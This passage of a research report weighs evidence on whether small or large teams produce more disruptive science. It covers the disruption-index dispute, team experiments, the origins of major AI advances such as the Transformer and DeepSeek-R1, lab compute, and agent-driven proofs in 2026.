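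| *Science* Breakthroughs of the Year | 0.26 | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Test of Time awards (computer science) | 0.55 | 0.94 | – | – | – |

The citation count performed best every time. Combining it with 1D improved the result by less than 0.005 on one collection and not at all on the other four. Adding the original D helped only for the Turing Award, a result based on 35 papers. This weakens the main evidence for 1D, because if citations alone can pick out prize-winning papers, success on this test doesn't show that an index detects disruption. Larger teams were already known to draw more citations, so the rise of 1D with team size may partly reflect that. The same doubt applies to *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (Kim, Kojaku and Ahn, 2025), which calculates a score from the whole citation network and also reports that the score identifies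 Nobel papers better than D does.

Zhou and colleagues also found problems with both measures. D was negatively correlated with the length of the reference list, while 1D was positively correlated with it, and more strongly. So Huang and Xie appear to be right that D depends on list length, which Lin, Yang and Wu deny, but Lin, Yang and Wu appear to be right that 1D has the opposite problem. 1D also gave review articles a higher average score than original research, although reviews mostly summarise what others have found. D correctly scored original research higher on average, but it kept changing with time, and for more than 60% of papers it was higher ten years after publication than after five.

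### Common ground and a test that would separate the two sides

Larger teams score lower on the original index, and Huang and Xie reproduced this with scores from a public dataset that one of the 2019 authors helped make. Larger teams score higher on 1D, which is better than the original index at finding prize-winning papers and also rises with the number of references. Huang and Xie say their data can't show what would happen if a given team added a member, and the same is true of the 2019 data. The average differences are small in most of the analyses, in either direction. The claim that small teams disrupt and large teams develop is therefore too strong as a general rule, and so is the opposite claim.

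Each side could run another test on data it already has. Lin, Yang and Wu could repeat, for the top 5% by D, their comparison of papers with equally long reference lists. Huang and Xie could check whether 1D still rises with team size among papers with the same numbers of references and citations. If the first test favours small teams and the slope in the second disappears, the 2019 finding will look much stronger.

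Closed data have slowed such checks. The 2019 study used the Web of Science, a commercial database, while most of its critics worked from open ones. *Disruption eruption* (Curry and Waltman, 2026) describes a similar dispute over a 2023 *Nature* paper that used the same disruption index to argue that science has become less disruptive. Its authors could not share their Web of Science data, so the critics had to use another database, and each side blamed the other for the inconsistencies. *Nature* took three years to publish the criticism and the reply.

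Better data won't help if the index measures the wrong thing. Larregue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, argue that no pattern of citations can reveal a breakthrough, and that researchers should decide what they mean by innovation before measuring it. Zhou and colleagues are more hopeful about indices, but they want a better test set of papers that people have identified as disruptive without looking at citation patterns and that are not famous enough to have won a Nobel Prize.

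D's defenders ran a small test of this kind, a survey of 20 researchers in which D had an AUC of 0.83 for telling the papers named as disruptive from those named as developing. But the survey gave respondents the sodium paper as an example of developing work, and a paper with a high D score as an example of disruptive work, so they may have learned to make the distinction that D makes. A fairer test would use many more judges, no examples chosen by either side, and pairs of papers from the same field and year with similar numbers of citations. The judges would decide which paper in each pair changed the direction of the field and which extended existing work. Researchers could then see which index agrees with the judges, and could also compare the number of authors without using an index. If the 2019 study is right, the papers that changed direction will have fewer authors than their partners,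 and if Huang and Xie are right, they will have more.

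## Why would the size of a team affect what it discovers?

The dispute over D is about whether small teams' papers are more disruptive. Experiments and studies of how teams organise their work offer another kind of evidence, about what changes inside a group as it grows. Some of these changes favour small teams and others favour large ones.

### The cost of coordination

Each person who joins a team adds a possible line of communication with each existing member. A team of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so a team of five has 10 pairs and a team of 50 has 1,225. The software engineer Frederick Brooks used this arithmetic in his 1975 book *The Mythical Man-Month* to explain why adding people to a late software project makes it later, a rule now called Brooks's law.

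The time people spend keeping in touch can grow quickly as a team gets larger. Suppose, as an invented example, that keeping in touch with each colleague takes 2% of a person's working time. In a team of five, each person spends 8% of their time this way, and the team does the work of 4.6 people. In a team of 25, each person spends 48%, and the team does the work of 13. Beyond 26 people, each newcomer takes up more of the team's time than they contribute, and a team of 50 does the work of one person.

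Real teams avoid most of this communication because not everyone has to talk to everyone else. If 50 people split into ten groups of five and only the group leaders talk across groups, the number of pairs who need to talk falls from 1,225 to 145. But most members then hear about other groups' work only through their leader, so the team saves time by becoming more hierarchical.

Even two people can lose more by coordinating than they gain by working together. *The cost of coordination can exceed the benefit of collaboration* (2020) reports a species-identification experiment in which people working alone improved their efficiency more than pairs of generalists did. Pairs with only one generalist did not differ significantly from people working alone.

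### Less effort per person, but fewer errors

People often work less hard in a group than alone, which psychologists call social loafing. Mao, Mason and colleagues (2016), in *An Experimental Study of Team Size and Performance on a Complex Task*, weighed this loss against the benefits of working together. They randomly assigned online workers to 47 teams of 1 to 32 people. Each team had one hour to find reports of damage in the same 1,567 tweets about a 2012 typhoon in the Philippines, work out where the damage had happened and put it on a map.

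In the largest teams, each person put in about 30% less effort than people working alone, although everyone's pay depended partly on their own working time. They also moved to easier work, spending about half as much time classifying damage and more time dismissing irrelevant tweets. Many complained that their team was too big to coordinate. Yet the maps kept improving as teams grew, contrary to what Brooks's law would suggest.

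A team of 16 should beat one person, so the researchers also compared each team with a similar number of people who had worked separately. They pooled the separate workers' reports and scored every map from 0 to 1, rewarding real events and penalising false ones. The pooled reports generally scored higher than the real teams at small sizes, but at 16 or more people the real teams were well ahead, averaging 0.535 against 0.348. The pooled reports included more of the real events, but they also accumulated mistakes because nobody corrected them.

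Only eight of the teams had 16 or more members, and the members were all strangers with an hour to organise themselves. The experiment shows that a large team can gain more from correcting its members' errors than it loses to loafing. It is weaker evidence about discovery, because the workers knew what kind of answer they were looking for.

### When a group beats its best member

A discovery may need only one very good answer, so a group that beats the average person may still do worse than the best person working alone. Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues (2021), in *Task complexity moderates group synergy*, tested this by asking 196 groups of three and 234 individuals to assign students to rooms. Students valued the rooms differently, and some could not share a room or be neighbours. The easiest version had six students, four rooms and two such rules, and a much harder one had 18 students,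 eight rooms and 18 rules.

The researchers compared each group with sets of three people who had worked alone. Groups scored higher than a randomly chosen member of the set, but slightly lower than the member who had done best in an earlier round. On the most complex version of the task, groups earned more points per minute than even the most efficient individual, but on simple versions they earned fewer.

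The timing data suggest why. Groups spent extra time exploring after they had found their best arrangement, and more time agreeing to stop. This extra time was about the same at every level of difficulty, but the time groups saved in reaching a good arrangement grew with difficulty. Groups also tried more arrangements, and more varied ones, but did not find better ones than the top individuals did. They failed 14% of the time to submit the best arrangement they had found, compared with 6% for the top individuals.

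A larger experiment shows that this pattern depends on the task. In *The Task Space*, 1,231 people worked on 20 tasks, alone or in groups of three or six. Groups beat a randomly chosen individual in 93% of the conditions but beat the best individual in only 26%. Depending on the task, their performance ranged from three times worse to 60% better than the best individual's. Greater difficulty helped groups with room assignment, as in the earlier experiment, but hurt them at Whac-a-Mole.

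These results count against the idea that a group will normally outperform its strongest member. If a problem depends on one person's insight, adding colleagues may mainly raise the chance that someone on the team will have it. The tasks are short and the groups small, so the results don't show the ideal size for a research team.

### Who leads, and where people work

Teams of the same size can divide the thinking very differently. Xu, Wu and Evans (2022), in *Flat teams drive scientific innovation*, used 89,575 statements from four journals in which authors reported who had done what. The researchers counted people who conceived, designed, supervised or wrote up the research as leaders, then calculated each team's L ratio, the share of its authors who led. A team of ten with two leaders has an L ratio of 0.2, and a flat team, in which everyone leads, has a ratio of 1.

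Most papers don't include such a statement, so the researchers trained a model to estimate the L ratio of 16.4 million more papers. Its estimates correlated with the reported ratios at 0.66. Flatter teams were more likely to combine topics that rarely appear together, and their papers were more disruptive. Those papers received fewer citations in their first ten years but more after 20. These differences remained when the researchers controlled for team size and compared papers by the same people.

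Small teams tend to be flatter, so some of their apparent advantage may come from having fewer people who only carry out instructions. If so, a large team could recover part of it by giving junior members a share in designing the research. But the kind of project may also determine the team's structure. A study that applies an established method to a large sample needs many people to collect data and few to plan, and it would probably not be disruptive however the team was organized. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the cause remains unclear.

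Distance seems to have a similar effect. *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas* (Lin, Frey and Wu, 2022) compared teams in one city with teams spread over several, using 20 million papers and 4 million patents. The share of papers with a positive D was 28% for teams in one city and 22% for teams whose members were more than 600 km apart on average. For patents, the shares were 67% and 55%.

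Most of this gap disappeared when the researchers controlled for field, period, team size, the people involved and several other differences. The share was then 20.4% for on-site papers and 19.5% for remote papers, and 58.2% for on-site patents and 56.5% for remote patents. Remote teams seem to be only slightly less disruptive than similar on-site teams.

The evidence on how people divide the work is stronger. The researchers followed 21,373 scientists who had published with both kinds of team. These scientists helped conceive the research in 63% of on-site cases but 51% of remote ones, while their part in performing experiments hardly changed. In remote teams, senior and junior researchers were also less likely than peers to conceive the research together. Two authors with similar citation records did so 33% of the time, compared with 23% when one had 10,000 times as many citations as the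 other. In on-site teams, the gap in citations made almost no difference.

Both studies use D, so the dispute over the index affects them too. Lingfei Wu, who worked on the 2019 study, also co-wrote both. Lin, Frey and Wu do not mention controlling for the length of the reference list, which critics consider the main source of error in D. The findings about who conceives the research and the finding that flat teams combine more unusual topics don't depend on the index.

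A team's history may also matter. Zeng, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Fresh teams are associated with original and multidisciplinary research*, found that teams with more members who had never worked together before produced more original papers. The link was stronger in larger teams. Newcomers should make coordination harder, but their contribution seems to outweigh that difficulty, at least in the papers that teams finish and publish.

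### More people or more kinds of expertise?

Larger teams can draw on more knowledge, and this should show in the sources they combine. Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2013), in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, examined 17.9 million papers. For each pair of journals in a paper's references, they checked whether papers cited the two together more or less often than expected by chance. They counted a paper's combinations as unusual if at least a tenth of its pairs were rarer than chance would predict.

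Unusual combinations of sources appeared in 36.1% of papers by single authors, 39.8% of those by two authors and 49.7% of those by three or more. Larger teams did this without giving up conventional sources. Papers that mixed the two were the most successful. Of those that added a few unusual combinations to a very conventional reference list, 9.1% were in the most cited 5%, compared with 2.1% of papers that were neither unusual nor especially conventional.

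The figures put all teams of three or more together, so they can't show whether 30 people do better than five. Lee, Walsh and Wang (2014) looked more closely at size in *Creativity in scientific teams*. They surveyed scientists in the United States about 1,493 projects and calculated the novelty of the resulting papers. Novelty rose with team size up to about seven authors and then fell, much as it did beyond ten authors in the 2019 study.

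The survey also asked which fields the authors came from and how the team divided its tasks. Once the researchers accounted for the variety of fields and tasks, team size was no longer significantly related to novelty. Extra people seem to help mainly when they know something different, so three people from three fields may score higher on novelty than seven from one. In at least half of the projects, all the authors came from a single field.

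The chance of a paper being among the most cited 1% kept rising with the number of authors, while variety had no direct effect. Lee and colleagues suggest that larger teams know more people who will notice and cite their work. If so, large teams get some of their citations by spreading their ideas more widely, not by having better ones.

The peak at seven authors depends on how team size is measured, because the decline in larger teams was no longer significant when the researchers used total staff or funding instead. Scientists may also recruit several specialists because their idea already needs them, in which case the novelty came before the team. The researchers partly tested this by dropping projects that had gone largely as planned. Variety still predicted novelty, but the decline in large teams was again not significant.

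### One large attempt or many small ones

A funder choosing between large and small teams also has to count how many attempts the same money buys. Suppose, with invented figures, that 30 people working as one team have a 20% chance of solving a problem, while each of ten teams of three has a 4% chance. The chance that at least one of the small teams succeeds is 1 − 0.96^10, or about 34%. Splitting up gives the better odds as long as each small team's chance is above about 2.2%.

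This calculation assumes that the teams fail independently, but they may all rely on the same idea. Suppose the idea has a 20% chance of being right, and each small team has a 20% chance of success if the idea is right and none if it's wrong. Each team's chance is still 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls to 0.2 × (1 − 0.8^10), about 18%. Splitting people up helps most when the teams try different approaches.

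The advantage also disappears when a problem needs equipment that a team of three can't get. If working without it cuts each small team's chance of success to 0.5%, the chance that at least one of ten teams succeeds is only about 5%.

| How 30 people work (invented figures) | Chance per team | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| One team of 30 | 20% | 20% |
| Ten teams of three with independent approaches | 4% | 34% |
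| Ten teams of three relying on the same idea | 4% | 18% |
| Ten teams of three without the equipment they need | 0.5% | 5% |

Somebody must also recognise which attempt succeeded. In the typhoon experiment, the pooled reports of separate workers contained more correct answers but also more wrong ones. Ten research teams may likewise produce one real advance and several false alarms. Unless a quick test can tell them apart, the funder must pay for extra checking.

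Lee and colleagues attribute the growth of teams partly to shared equipment and large databases. No group of three could build and run LIGO, the observatory that detects gravitational waves. But *North-south scientific collaborations on research datasets* describes how LIGO's scientists work in clusters of smaller teams under several tiers of leaders. A large organisation can therefore pay for the instrument and still leave parts of the research to small groups.

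AI developers face a similar choice over compute. A few researchers can test an idea in a small experiment, so a lab can run many of these at once. But the lab can't split up the long training run that follows, because ten models each trained with a tenth of the compute are no substitute for one trained with all of it. The lab then has to decide whose idea goes into the main run, and it may not choose a small team's idea even if it is good.

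## Where have major AI advances come from?

Labs rarely explain how they choose what goes into a main training run, but researchers can often trace where the ideas came from. *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (Liang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) does this for papers at the main AI conferences up to 2020, the kind of papers missing from the 2019 study of team size.

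### Company and university papers up to 2020

Liang and colleagues sorted the papers by where their authors worked. Papers written entirely by company researchers in 2015 were 74% more likely than all-academic papers to be in the most cited 10% five years later. Company papers also had a 42% higher average disruption score (D). University papers were more novel, with a median novelty score 2.8 times higher than that of company papers in 2020.

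The result on D is the weakest of these. The researchers controlled for team size, subfield and seniority when they modelled citations and novelty, and larger teams did better on both, as they usually do in other fields. They published no such model for D. Scores on D also cluster so close to zero that a 42% gap between two averages may be tiny in absolute terms, and the study did not adjust for the length of reference lists.

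Among papers that academics and company researchers wrote together, those whose first and last authors both worked in companies drew more citations, while those led by academics tended to be more novel.

Universities also lost their lead in building models. Among 173 notable language and vision models, most of the leading ones still came from universities around 2012. In 2022, companies produced 25 leading models and universities two.

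These figures describe a period that has ended. By 2025 companies produced nearly all notable models, according to Stanford's AI Index, and they publish less about their best systems. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 listed the company as its author and left out the model's size and training compute, so a study based on author lists would get almost no information from it. AI agents also now do part of the research.

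The study can't show whether small labs do better than large ones, because it treats all companies alike. Five people at a start-up and five people at Google both count as a company team.

### Who had the idea and who scaled it up

Well-known advances show more clearly how ideas pass from one group to another. Researchers measure the compute used for them by counting floating-point operations (FLOP), the additions and multiplications that chips carry out.

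In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto trained AlexNet, an image-recognition network, on two gaming graphics chips in less than a week. In the field's main contest, the correct label was missing from its five best guesses for 15.3% of the pictures, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs had trained networks with a similar basic design in 1989, and the training pictures came from ImageNet, a collection that six other researchers had described in 2009. The three Toronto researchers' contribution was to make a large network of this kind work, which they did with cheap hardware.

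The eight researchers who developed the Transformer also needed little hardware. Barnett (2025) calculated in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* that all the experiments in their paper used a total of 4 × 10^19 FLOP. They ran them on one machine whose eight chips together had less than a tenth of the speed of a single H100, the Nvidia chip that later became the standard unit for measuring AI compute. They built on attention, which lets a model weigh which earlier words matter most. Three academics had introduced it for translation in 2014.

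OpenAI, then a small lab, took the design furthest. Its first GPT model had four authors and 0.12 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. GPT-2 had six authors and 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-3 had 31 authors and 175 billion. GPT-3 kept nearly the same design as GPT-2, but it could often do a new task after seeing a few examples in its prompt. Ten OpenAI researchers had already published formulas that predicted how a model's errors would fall as its size, data and compute grew, which gave the company a reason to expect that a much larger model would perform better.

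Training GPT-3 took about 8,000 times as much compute as all the experiments in the Transformer paper. OpenAI trained it on a cluster provided by Microsoft, which had agreed a year earlier to invest $1 billion in the company. A small team at a large lab developed the Transformer, and a larger team at a small lab scaled it up with Microsoft's money and computers.

Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, have a similar history. In 2022 nine researchers at Google showed that large models solved more problems when their prompts contained worked examples. One of them, Jason Wei, moved to OpenAI and worked on o1, the reasoning model that the company previewed in September 2024. OpenAI credited more than 200 people for o1 and named about 20 of them as foundational contributors. On a qualifying exam for the US mathematics olympiad, o1 solved 74% of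 the problems in a single attempt, while the earlier GPT-4o solved 12%.

Google's 2025 report on its Gemini 2.5 models lists about 3,300 authors. The list covers a whole project group, so it can't show who had which idea. The table lists these advances alongside DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model.

| Advance | Year | People credited | Employer | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 3 | University of Toronto | 5 × 10^17 |
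| Transformer | 2017 | 8 | Google | 4 × 10^19, all experiments |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 31 | OpenAI | 3 × 10^23 |
| o1 | 2024 | More than 200 | OpenAI | Undisclosed |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2025 | About 200 | DeepSeek | 3 × 10^24, mostly for the model it started from |
| Gemini 2.5 | 2025 | About 3,300 | Google | Undisclosed |

The number of people credited for a major AI advance grew about a thousandfold in 13 years, partly because the custom for giving credit changed. The Transformer paper lists the eight people who designed and tested an idea, while the Gemini report lists nearly everyone who helped build a product. The roughly 20 foundational contributors to o1 are a fairer comparison with those eight.

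### How DeepSeek caught up with a small staff

DeepSeek is the best-known recent case of a small lab matching a leading model. The Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer set it up in 2023, and it had fewer than 200 staff, according to press reports, when it released R1 in January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by further training V3, a general model it had released a few weeks earlier.

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips for about two months. Nvidia made the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips, to comply with US export rules. The run took 2.8 million chip-hours, or $5.6 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. Turning V3 into R1 took about another 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at the same rate.

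DeepSeek's report says the $5.6 million excludes earlier research and experiments, though many people compared it with the billions that American labs were spending. At OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax, the final training runs for released models used between 10% and 23% of research compute. If V3's run used a similar share, DeepSeek's total research compute would have cost about $25 million to $58 million. The total may have been higher, because DeepSeek also trained other models that year.

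The company also had far more chips than one training run used. High-Flyer had bought about 10,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips before the United States restricted their export. In early 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that High-Flyer and DeepSeek together had access to about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation. That would be roughly an eighth of OpenAI's computing capacity at the end of 2024, so DeepSeek had a small staff but substantial computing resources.

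### What DeepSeek invented and what it borrowed

Barnett traced 17 of the technical ideas used to pre-train DeepSeek's V3 to their sources and found that DeepSeek had developed five. The other 12, including the Transformer and methods for training with less precise numbers to save memory, came from companies and universities in several countries. Two of DeepSeek's five were tests or adaptations of techniques that OpenAI and Meta had published.

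The most important of the five reduced the computation needed to run a very large model. V3 is a mixture of experts, a model with many parts, called experts, only a few of which process each token. It therefore uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters at a time. Google researchers had shown in 2017 that such models could work for language. DeepSeek split the experts into smaller, more specialised ones and kept a few that process every token.

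A mixture-of-experts model can fail if it sends most tokens to a few experts and leaves the rest untrained. Developers usually prevent this by adding a penalty to the training objective, which can make the model worse at its main task. DeepSeek instead gave each expert an adjustable bias that makes the model less likely to choose it when it gets too many tokens and more likely when it gets too few.

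Another idea, multi-head latent attention, saves memory. As a model generates text, it stores information about every earlier token to avoid recomputing it, and in a long text this can fill a chip's memory. DeepSeek's models store a compressed version and reconstruct what they need from it.

R1 depended on a different set of ideas, which came after pre-training. About ten DeepSeek researchers had introduced its main training method, group relative policy optimization, in a 2024 paper on mathematics. The model writes several answers to the same problem, and a program gives each answer a score, or reward. The method then compares every answer with the others in its group:

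advantage of an answer = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a model writes four answers and only one is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the average, divided by the standard deviation, so the correct answer gets 0.75 / 0.43, or about 1.7, and each wrong answer gets about −0.6. Training then makes the correct answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely. The usual method needed a second model, often as large as the first, to estimate how good an answer should be. Comparing the answers with each other makes the second model unnecessary.

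DeepSeek first applied trial-and-reward training to V3 without showing it any human examples of reasoning. The resulting model, R1-Zero, improved from about 16% to over 70% on the same olympiad qualifying exam and learned to write longer chains of reasoning. But its answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed languages. For R1 itself, DeepSeek first trained on a small set of readable examples, then alternated between trial-and-reward training and training on selected answers. R1 scored 79.8% on the exam, about the same as the newest version of o1, which scored 79.2%.

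DeepSeek named 18 of the roughly 200 people credited for R1 as core contributors, including most of the researchers who had introduced its training method. A small team therefore had the idea and developed it into a leading model, as Lin and colleagues' findings on teams that conceive work together might suggest. The rest of the company supplied V3, and without it the team would have had no model good enough to train with the method.

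DeepSeek was following an approach that OpenAI had already shown to work. OpenAI had not published how it trained o1, but it had announced that reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on long chains of reasoning produced a large improvement, so others knew what to try. In January 2025, OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek denied doing so deliberately but acknowledged that web pages in its training data contained some text written by those models.

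R1 is good evidence that a small lab can match a leading lab within about four months of a capability jump and publish the method, but weaker evidence that a small lab will make the jump first.

### How much compute a new idea needs

Barnett listed 36 ideas used to pre-train DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3, and estimated how much compute the experiments in each original paper used. About half of the ideas would still have been possible if everyone had been limited to eight H100 chips, and about half if everyone had been limited to the compute it took to train GPT-2.

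Based on these figures, a few researchers with modest equipment could have found many of the ideas in today's models. Yet only seven of the 36 came from universities, by Barnett's classification. Compute alone doesn't explain this, since many of the companies' ideas also came from experiments that used little of it. Companies may have had more of the relevant people, or understood better which problems arise when a model gets large.

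Some ideas need a lot of hardware but hardly any computation. Barnett judged the computation negligible for nine of the 36 ideas, because they change how chips share the work and not what the model learns. Their inventors still had to test them on many chips at once. Testing one method for splitting a model across machines took hardware equivalent to about 480 H100s. Eight of the nine ideas came from companies, which suggests that researchers outside large organisations would have trouble discovering, or even noticing, this type of improvement.

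The estimate for eight chips may also overstate what small groups could have done. Barnett has no hardware figure for 13 of the ideas, and 12 of those date from 2022 or later, when experiments had become larger. All five of DeepSeek's ideas are among the 13. DeepSeek's experiments on compressed attention took about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, about half as much compute as training GPT-3 and about 3,900 times as much as the Transformer paper.

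Among ideas that needed more than negligible computation, the compute needed for a new idea grew about 2.5-fold a year. Barnett calculated that if the trend continued, the typical idea in 2028 would need hardware equivalent to about 1,000 H100s. At around $30,000 a chip, that hardware would cost roughly $30 million, which a well-funded start-up could afford but a university department could not.

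These estimates count only published experiments, so they exclude work that closed labs kept private. They also leave out failed trials, the earlier work that each idea built on, and later tests at full scale. They cover only pre-training, so they miss the kind of idea that produced o1 and R1. Barnett thinks researchers with less compute would adapt by running smaller experiments and giving up on bad ideas sooner. That would help small teams, but nobody can measure it from the published record.

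### What large and small labs have now

Five AI developers have far more compute than the others. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for the end of 2025 as the equivalent number of H100 chips, including compute for research, training and serving customers.

| Large lab | Compute used, in H100 equivalents | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
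| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either could have been ahead. OpenAI's total had risen about 17-fold in two years, and roughly half of its 2025 total went to research and training. Spending has kept growing since. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure from July to September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

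OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each employ thousands of people, but their staff counts are hard to compare. At companies like Google, Epoch AI counts only the main AI division, so it may leave out support staff of the kind it counts at OpenAI. Companies also differ in how much work they contract out. A large lab's headcount is therefore a poor measure of how many people do research there.

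Several well-funded small labs have started in the past few years. In *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, Kahn (2026) calls them "neolabs" and notes that veterans of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic founded many of them. The table shows four of these labs.

| Small lab | Staff | Resources | Released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | 10 in September 2024 | Over $7 billion raised | No notable model or paper by July 2026 |
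| Reflection AI | About 320 | Billion-dollar compute agreements | Beam, a model with downloadable weights, in October 2026 |
| Ineffable Intelligence | Undisclosed; seven cofounders | $1.1 billion seed round | No release reported by September 2026 |
| Discovery Loop | 43 in December 2026 | $1.2 billion seed round | Early results to a few companies only |

Ilya Sutskever, who worked on AlexNet and at OpenAI, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024 to work on safe superintelligence without the distraction of selling products. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) describes a July deal with Nvidia that should give the company about ten times as much compute. Nvidia invested after seeing some of Safe Superintelligence's secret research, and Sutskever said his company now had research worth scaling up. In August, Globes' *SSI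 could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) suggested its first product might be close.

Reflection AI is the only one of the four to have released a model for anyone to use. It has about 320 employees, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch, which puts it near the upper limit of what counts as a small lab here. *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam* (Forlini, 2026) reports that it also has several agreements with US government agencies, in addition to its compute deals. Beam, which has 501 billion parameters, is not a capability jump. It scores below the best Chinese models on a common test of computer tasks, as does a larger open model that Meta released a day earlier, according to *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* (Marshall, 2026). Reflection is betting that customers will choose Beam because it uses fewer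 tokens to finish a task, which may be a good business.

David Silver left Google DeepMind to start Ineffable Intelligence, which plans to reach superintelligence through reinforcement learning. Four of the six cofounders who joined in September had been his colleagues at DeepMind. Three of them had worked with him on AlphaStar, a 2019 system that beat top human players at the video game StarCraft II.

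Discovery Loop, the youngest of the four, builds AI to solve problems in machine learning, science and engineering. In *Our Seed Round*, Dean (2026) writes that its 43 people already run experiments on a scale comparable to much larger organisations, and that each is at least ten times as productive as people elsewhere, but he doesn't say which metrics he used. His cofounders include Quoc Le, one of the nine Google researchers behind the 2022 work on step-by-step reasoning. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has invested in both Discovery Loop and Safe Superintelligence.

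These labs have enough money to test many ideas. Discovery Loop's $1.2 billion would pay for more than 200 training runs at the price DeepSeek reported for V3. But it would cover only about 11 days of Anthropic's compute spending in the third quarter of 2026, and the $7 billion Safe Superintelligence has raised would cover about nine weeks. A small lab that finds something important will probably need a much larger partner to scale it up, as OpenAI needed Microsoft for GPT-3.

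The new labs are also too young to judge. Two of the four have existed for about a year or less. Their founders trained at large labs, so a breakthrough at one of them would be partly a product of the large lab its founders came from.

### Failed attempts leave no record

The history of AI advances has a serious survivorship bias because people study the successful attempts and never see the failures. AlexNet, built by three people, is famous because it won the 2012 ImageNet competition, but nobody has counted the other three-person teams that tried to improve image recognition that year and failed.

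Suppose that 1,000 teams of three people each have a 1% chance of a breakthrough, and ten teams of 100 people each have a 30% chance. On average, the small teams would make ten breakthroughs in total and the large teams would make three. A historian who looked only at those 13 breakthroughs would conclude that small teams are much better, although each large team was 30 times as likely to succeed. Per person, the two groups do about equally well, with roughly one breakthrough for every 300 people.

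The bias affects large labs too. Outsiders know little about how many ideas a company like OpenAI has tested and dropped. A large lab can hide the failures of its small teams, while a small lab that fails may close without publishing anything. Researchers don't know the total number of attempts at either kind of lab, so they can't calculate success rates.

Company databases have a similar gap. Epoch AI has no formal rules for which companies it tracks, and it prioritizes those with models near the frontier or major commercial importance. A small lab is therefore more likely to enter the data after it has done well. DeepSeek is easy to study for the same reason, so it would be a mistake to treat it as a typical lab of under 200 people.

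The new small labs could help researchers avoid this problem, because their founders raised so much money that journalists listed the labs before they had produced anything. Besides Ineffable and Safe Superintelligence, Kahn names Thinking Machines, Sakana AI, Recursive Superintelligence, Core Automation and Adaption Labs. Researchers could record each listed lab's staff, funding and compute now, then check in five years what each had produced, including any that had closed.

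## What does team size mean when AI agents do much of the work?

In five years, staff numbers may be a poorer guide to what a lab can do than they are now, because one person can already direct dozens of AI agents. In four cases from 2026, teams of one to about 30 people used agents to get results in mathematics and cryptography that specialists had missed or had expected to take much longer.

| Result | People | Model or system | Time and computing | Check |
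|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem | One researcher, using a platform built by four people | Unreleased Anthropic model | 11 days, dozens of agents, about 6 billion output tokens | Proof checker |
| Computer-checked classification of finite simple groups | 31 credited, four of them as core contributors | AxiomProver, Axiom Math's own system | 24 days, dozens of agents | Proof checker |
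| Attack on the HAWK signature scheme | One researcher | Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview | 60 hours, about $100,000 | Running the attack |
| Proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture | Two leaders at a start-up | Start-up's system on an unreleased Anthropic model | Proof found on the third day of a run | Proof checker and outside experts |

### How the four projects worked

Fermat's Last Theorem is the statement that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first proof in 1995. Lean is a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Mathematicians were already rewriting Wiles's proof in Lean, and expected the job to take years, when agents at Anthropic wrote the whole proof in 13 million lines of code. The researcher in charge, Tianyi Peng, only occasionally told them which part to work on next.

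Calling this a one-person project leaves out earlier work by other people. The agents' first attempts failed because they lost track of the state of the project. They succeeded after switching to Prove2Me, a platform that Peng had built with three others, according to DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University. Prove2Me maps how each statement depends on smaller ones, so an agent can look up which pieces are ready to prove. Coordination problems slow down large human teams, and here they stopped a team of agents until it switched to a tool that people had designed.

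*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a second run with 1,000 agents, no Prove2Me and no researcher steering. A group that size has 499,500 possible pairs, far too many for everyone to keep in touch. One agent led, and the other 999 claimed tasks and left notes in a shared database. They finished in 28.7 hours and used a third as many output tokens as the first run. At the list price in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), those tokens would cost about $80,000, not counting the text that the agents read. But the agents in the first run had done part of the planning, so the new agents started with a list of 59 intermediate milestones and 47 smaller results that the earlier agents had already proved.

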